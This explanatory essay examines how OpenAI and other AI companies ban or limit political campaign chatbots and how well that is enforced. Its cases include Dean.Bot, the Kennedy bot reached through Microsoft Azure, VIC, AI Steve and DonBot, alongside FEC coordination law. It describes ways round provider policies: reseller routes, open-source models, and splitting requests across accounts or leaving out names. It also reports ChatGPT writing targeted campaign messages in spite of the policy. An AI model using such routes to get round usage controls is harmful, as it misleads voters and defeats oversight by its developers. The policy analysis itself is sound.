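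Under US law, if a group pays for a message in cooperation with a candidate, the message counts as an in-kind contribution, meaning a donation of goods or services instead of money. Super PACs may not make contributions to candidates. According to the Federal Election Commission's *Coordinated communications periods*, a message must meet all three parts, or prongs, of a test to be a "coordinated communication".

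The payment prong concerns who paid. We Deserve Better hired Delphi, so an outside group paid for Dean.Bot and the bot meets this prong.

The conduct prong concerns the dealings between the payer and the candidate. It is met even if the payer suggests a message and the candidate only agrees to it. If Krisiloff had proposed the bot and Phillips had agreed, the bot would probably have met this prong too. The permission that OpenAI's wording called for is therefore close to what counts against a super PAC under the election rules.

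Dean.Bot probably did not meet the content prong, which concerns the kind of message. The prong covers certain broadcast advertisements and several types of "public communication", a term that leaves out most unpaid material on the internet. Owens and McCoy (2024), in *FEC to Reconsider Regulation of Free Online Political Advocacy*, describe a long-standing exception for internet communications not "placed for a fee". In *Internet Communications* (2006), the FEC justified lighter treatment on the grounds that almost anyone can publish online cheaply, while reaching people by television or radio usually costs money. We Deserve Better put the bot on its own website and did not pay another site to carry it, so the bot would probably not have been a coordinated communication even with Phillips's explicit consent. Paid advertisements on Google or Facebook inviting people to try it could have been,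 if he had also agreed to those.

However, the rules also cover coordinated spending on things other than coordinated communications. When the FEC adopted the internet exception, it explained that if a political committee pays a blogger to write and post a message, the payment can be a contribution even though the post is not. By the same reasoning, the fee paid to Delphi could have been an illegal contribution to Phillips while the bot itself was exempt.

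The scope of the exception has long been disputed. *Campaign Legal Center v. FEC* concerns Correct the Record, a political committee that relied heavily on the exception while supporting Hillary Clinton in 2016. Campaign Legal Center alleged that the committee had spent close to $6 million in coordination with her campaign, including on polls and teams of fact-checkers. In 2022 a federal court read the exception as covering unpaid internet messages themselves, but not everything that goes into them. A fee for building a website's chatbot lies somewhere between the two, because it is more closely tied to the online message than a poll is but is also a substantial payment to an outside company, much like the payment to the blogger.

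The dilemma is real, though the danger comes more from paying for the bot than from the bot's conversations with voters. A cautious lawyer would still have told We Deserve Better not to ask Phillips for his consent. A candidate could perhaps reduce the risk by publicly allowing anyone to make a labelled clone, which would look less like agreeing to one group's proposal. The simpler solution is for the campaign to run the bot itself, as Clark Dean chose to do, which avoids any question of coordination with an outside group. Neither arrangement would have satisfied OpenAI in January 2024, because it separately banned applications for political campaigning, even with the candidate's consent.

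## Whether OpenAI's rule has kept candidate chatbots out of elections

The ban matters only if OpenAI can enforce it, and its enforcement record since Dean.Bot is mixed. Within five months, OpenAI had cut off two more AI candidates. But six weeks after Dean.Bot went down, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign was running a chatbot on OpenAI's models, and Takahiro Anno's avatar used GPT-4 throughout his campaign in Tokyo that summer. On the day OpenAI suspended Delphi, Connecticut Public (2024) published an interview that included a warning that such a ban might be hard to enforce, particularly in local races, though Microsoft turned out to be a bigger problem than local races.

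### Kennedy's chatbot and the route through Microsoft

Kennedy's campaign had a chatbot on its website, separate from the Kennedy clone that Delphi had built for Chat2024. A spokesperson called it an interactive FAQ to help volunteers with the rules for getting Kennedy on the ballot. It described his views in the third person and called him "Bobby", so it did not impersonate him. Still, OpenAI had ruled out applications for political campaigns in January, and the chatbot was one.

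Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s campaign got its chatbot through other companies rather than directly from OpenAI. According to WIRED's *Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s Microsoft-Powered Chatbot Is Back Online* (2024), the website's source code pointed to LiveChatAI, a company that sells customer-support chatbots to businesses. LiveChatAI used Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models with extra security and compliance features.

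OpenAI seems to have known little about the Kennedy campaign's bot. When WIRED asked on Thursday 29 February 2024, a spokesperson said the company had no indication that the bot was built directly on its services, and suggested that LiveChatAI might be going through Microsoft. LiveChatAI's co-founder would not confirm which models a client used. On Friday, Microsoft confirmed that LiveChatAI was using its Azure service, and said that its customers were not bound by OpenAI's terms of service and that the bot did not break Microsoft's own rules. LiveChatAI had no rule against campaigns either, so nobody who dealt with the Kennedy campaign had forbidden the bot.

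Microsoft also said that it had tested the bot a little and found "appropriate caveats to help prevent misinformation". In WIRED's tests, however, when reporters in New York and Alabama asked how to register to vote, the bot linked to a page about registering for Kennedy's We the People Party in California. Asked repeatedly whether vaccines cause autism, it answered that Kennedy believed there was a link, which described his views fairly but was a poor answer to the question. A candidate chatbot can therefore mislead voters even when it sticks to the candidate's positions, although worries about such bots usually concern answers that stray from them.

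On the afternoon of Sunday 3 March, after more questions from WIRED, the chatbot disappeared and its window read "Chatbot not found." It was back about 24 hours later. Neither the campaign nor any of the three companies explained the outage to WIRED, so the cause could have been a brief attempt at enforcement, a nervous supplier or a technical fault. OECD's *RFK Jr. Campaign's AI Chatbot Spreads Misinformation, Circumvents OpenAI Ban*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, ends its summary with the bot going offline and omits its return. Anyone relying on that summary would wrongly count the case as a success for the ban.

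OpenAI could stop Delphi because Delphi had an account with OpenAI. To stop the Kennedy bot, it would have needed Microsoft to act against a customer that had broken none of Microsoft's rules. Microsoft had reportedly invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, so OpenAI was also in a weak position to pressure Microsoft.

OpenAI has since narrowed this gap, though probably not enough to catch the same bot. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, 17 days after the midterm elections, require OpenAI's approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave model routers and AI gateways as examples, and that approved providers must look into suspected misuse and align their enforcement. An application that only builds a model into its own features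 does not need approval, but must still follow the other policies. LiveChatAI sold finished chatbots, so it would probably fall under that exception. The policies do not mention Microsoft.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* deals with the problem more directly. It expressly covers customers who use Anthropic's Claude models through cloud providers, as well as the end users of products that contain them. Under similar wording, the Kennedy campaign could not have argued that the rules didn't apply to models accessed through Microsoft, but someone would still have had to notice the bot and cut it off.

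### VIC, AI Steve and DonBot

Victor Miller, a 42-year-old resident of Cheyenne, Wyoming, filed to run for mayor in 2024 and gave the name of his customized chatbot, VIC, to appear on the ballot. VIC stood for "virtual integrated citizen", and Miller said it would make all the political decisions. It did not imitate any existing politician. AI Steve, a British chatbot, was an AI version of Steve Endacott, a businessman who was standing for Parliament that summer and promoting the bot himself.

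CNN's *Mayor AI?* (2024) reported that OpenAI shut down its tools for both men in June. Both had publicised their bots, so OpenAI could have learned of them from the news without any detection system. The shutdown could not remove either man from the ballot or stop him from looking for another model.

These cases show that OpenAI did not limit its rule to bots that spoke as a politician without the politician's consent. Endacott had obviously agreed to AI Steve, and VIC needed nobody's consent. David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, told CNN that AI candidacies were a gimmick and that lawmakers did not need to address them because nobody would vote for one. If he was right, OpenAI's two clearest successes after Dean.Bot were against bots that posed little danger.

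DonBot imitated Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, without his agreement. Beyer had no plans to debate his challengers again before the November 2024 election, so one of them, the independent Bentley Hensel, made the chatbot to answer in his place. According to the Washington Examiner's *Independent candidate creates AI chatbot of Virginia incumbent who refused debate*, Hensel's campaign said the bot used only public information from Beyer's website and policy positions. Voters could question the bot, and Hensel planned to debate Beyer's policies on 17 October, along with another independent.

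OpenAI is not known to have acted against DonBot. If Hensel used another company's model, it had no power to.

Of these bots, DonBot comes closest to the bots made by candidates' opponents that Paul Barrett warned about when Dean.Bot launched, although Hensel said openly what it was. Disclosing this did not remove his conflict of interest, because he chose the material for his opponent's answers and stood to gain if they came out weak or evasive. But a rule requiring Beyer's consent would have let an incumbent avoid the debate and also block the bot that replaced him. A bot that quoted Beyer's published positions, with links, would have served voters nearly as well without speaking in his name.

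### OpenAI's rule in 2026

OpenAI's current usage policies ban political campaigning in the same line as lobbying and election interference. A help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, explains what the ban covers. OpenAI had the same rule in place by June 2026. The key term is "scaled campaign messaging", which means mass-produced or automated messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. These can be text, audio or images, and the advocacy can be implied.

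Campaigns may use OpenAI's products, such as ChatGPT, for internal work like writing staff memos, summarizing polls, planning events and helping with code. They may also use them to draft public material, such as speeches and slogans, as long as a person delivers it.

They may not use it to produce campaign emails, texts, robocalls or social media posts at scale, or to decide which voters get which message. Individually tailored messages are not allowed even if a person checks each one before it goes out. A campaign can therefore ask for a stump speech attacking its opponent on taxes, but not for separate emails making the same attack to retirees and students.

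OpenAI also prohibits public-facing campaign chatbots, and it applies the restrictions to everyone, not only official campaigns. Dean.Bot would break this rule as clearly as it broke the January 2024 rule. It would not be exempt because it carried a disclaimer, had Phillips's consent or was ordered by a super PAC. The rule would also bar the Dean Machine and the Convos texting bots from using OpenAI's models.

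OpenAI's separate rules on identity are less clear. OpenAI forbids using a person's voice without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", so that clause might allow a clearly labelled clone. It also forbids impersonation but doesn't define the term. This ambiguity hardly matters for a campaign bot, because the ban on campaign chatbots covers it anyway.

OpenAI has changed its reason for the ban. In 2024 it wanted to learn how persuasive its tools were. It now wants to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. Research could have settled the first concern, and much of that research has now been done. It is harder to tell when a society has finished adapting, so the ban has become more open-ended, even though OpenAI still presents it as a way to allow more time.

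The short and long versions of the rule are also inconsistent. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, pointed out that the formal policy bans any use for political campaigning, while OpenAI's election statement leaves room for some. A campaign manager who read only the usage policies would reasonably conclude that ChatGPT could not help with a speech, although the help page permits it.

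### What other companies allow

Anthropic's rules are mainly about deception. The company bans systems that falsely appear to come from a real candidate, including unlabelled synthetic media. It also bans automated calls or messages to voters that hide their artificial origin. A clearly labelled Dean.Bot might be allowed, but its makers could still have broken the ban on intentionally concealing who sponsors a political message, because their disclaimer did not mention the super PAC.

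Anthropic recently loosened its rules on ordinary campaigning. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, reports that the company dropped a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting" based on individual data, which OpenAI still forbids. Anthropic set out the changes in October in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), and they took effect on 12 November, nine days after the midterms.

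Anthropic was already treating some campaign work as legitimate that spring. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones, including requests to create campaign content. Models lost marks for refusing legitimate requests. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent, which shows that the models could follow Anthropic's distinction in a test Anthropic had written. The results are weaker evidence of how the models would respond to users who disguise what they are doing.

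In March 2024, WIRED found that the terms of service of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Mistral did not address politics directly. According to Bernard's June 2026 account, Google, Microsoft and Meta had added little about chatbots. Google's election page covered search, advertising and YouTube, but not rules against making deceptive content with its Gemini models. Microsoft did not appear to have updated its 2024 commitments. Meta promised labels for AI-generated advertising but gave no information about safeguards for its Meta AI assistant or its Llama models, although Llama's terms forbid disinformation.

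Llama is the hardest of these to police because a campaign can download it and run it on its own computers, leaving Meta no account to suspend. The makers of Dean.Bot had planned to move to open-source models for this reason. OpenAI can keep candidate chatbots off its own models, but a campaign it turns away can use many other suppliers.

### What campaigns write in private

OpenAI has had more trouble with campaign messages that people draft in ChatGPT and then send themselves. Its 2023 rules already banned producing campaign material in high volumes or aiming it at particular demographic groups. That April, it told Semafor that it was building a classifier to flag requests for large amounts of campaign or lobbying text.

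That August, The Washington Post tested the rules by asking ChatGPT for a message encouraging suburban women in their 40s to vote for Trump and a case to convince a city dweller in their 20s to vote for Biden. ChatGPT wrote both immediately, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. Soon after OpenAI's January 2024 post, the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary paid subscription to make personalized campaign ads in about five minutes. So around the time OpenAI took a labelled chatbot away from Phillips's supporters, ChatGPT would still write the targeted persuasion that OpenAI had cited as its reason for banning campaign tools.

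The 2026 rule is hard to apply to such drafts because it distinguishes between speeches and emails. Someone drafting a single paragraph may not have decided which it will be, and ChatGPT can't determine that either. The distinction has a rationale, since a speech needs a person to deliver it and an email can go to a million people at once.

OpenAI is more confident about its enforcement. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), the company says its detection and enforcement have kept improving since 2024 and that it restricts or terminates abusers' access. It describes acting against people who interfere with elections, discourage voting or hide where AI content came from. It also restates the ban on scaled campaign messaging, but gives no figures for campaigns warned or suspended under it.

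For the midterms, OpenAI also opened an Election Operations Center, which it planned to run until all votes were counted. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said the centre would bring teams together to respond quickly and enforce the company's policies, according to WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026). Some of the safeguards are easy to automate, such as having ChatGPT draw a cartoon instead of a realistic image when a user asks for a picture of long voting lines. OpenAI estimated that in the month before the 2024 election, ChatGPT turned down more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates and President Biden. A famous name in an image request is easy to spot, but a paragraph about taxes doesn't show whether a student, a reporter or a campaign will use it.

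### Why a public bot is easier to police

OpenAI objects to mass-producing campaign emails or sending them automatically, but the text of any one email can be innocent, and the sending may happen in software that OpenAI never sees. A user can also ask for one message at a time, leave out the candidate's name or split the work among several accounts. To catch all of this, OpenAI would have to read private conversations closely and guess their purpose, and it would wrongly refuse many people who are allowed to write about politics.

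A public campaign chatbot openly breaks the rule. It names its candidate and must be easy for voters to find, which makes it easy for reporters and rival campaigns to find too. They can question it, save the answers and ask the model's maker for comment. If the developer has an account with that maker, the maker can enforce the rule by suspending that one account.

OpenAI's dealings with FiscalNote, a Washington company, followed a similar pattern in 2023. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reports that OpenAI objected to how the company advertised VoterVoice, a product that helps interest groups send hundreds of millions of targeted messages to elected officials. OpenAI did not object to SmartCheck, which used ChatGPT to coach advocacy groups on their email campaigns.

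OpenAI used to review developers' applications before launch, which gave it another way to find such products. It stopped making developers wait for approval in October 2022, dropped the requirement to register applications two weeks later, and has since relied on automated and manual monitoring. The earlier review would have required Delphi to describe Dean.Bot before any voter spoke to it. Under the monitoring system, OpenAI acted on Dean.Bot after questions from the Post, and WIRED traced the Kennedy bot to Microsoft.

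Relying on reporters has limits. American newspapers were looking for AI stories in the New Hampshire primary, but a bot in a race that nobody covers could run until election day. Publicity doesn't always get a bot shut down either, since AI Anno received publicity and still ran without interruption.
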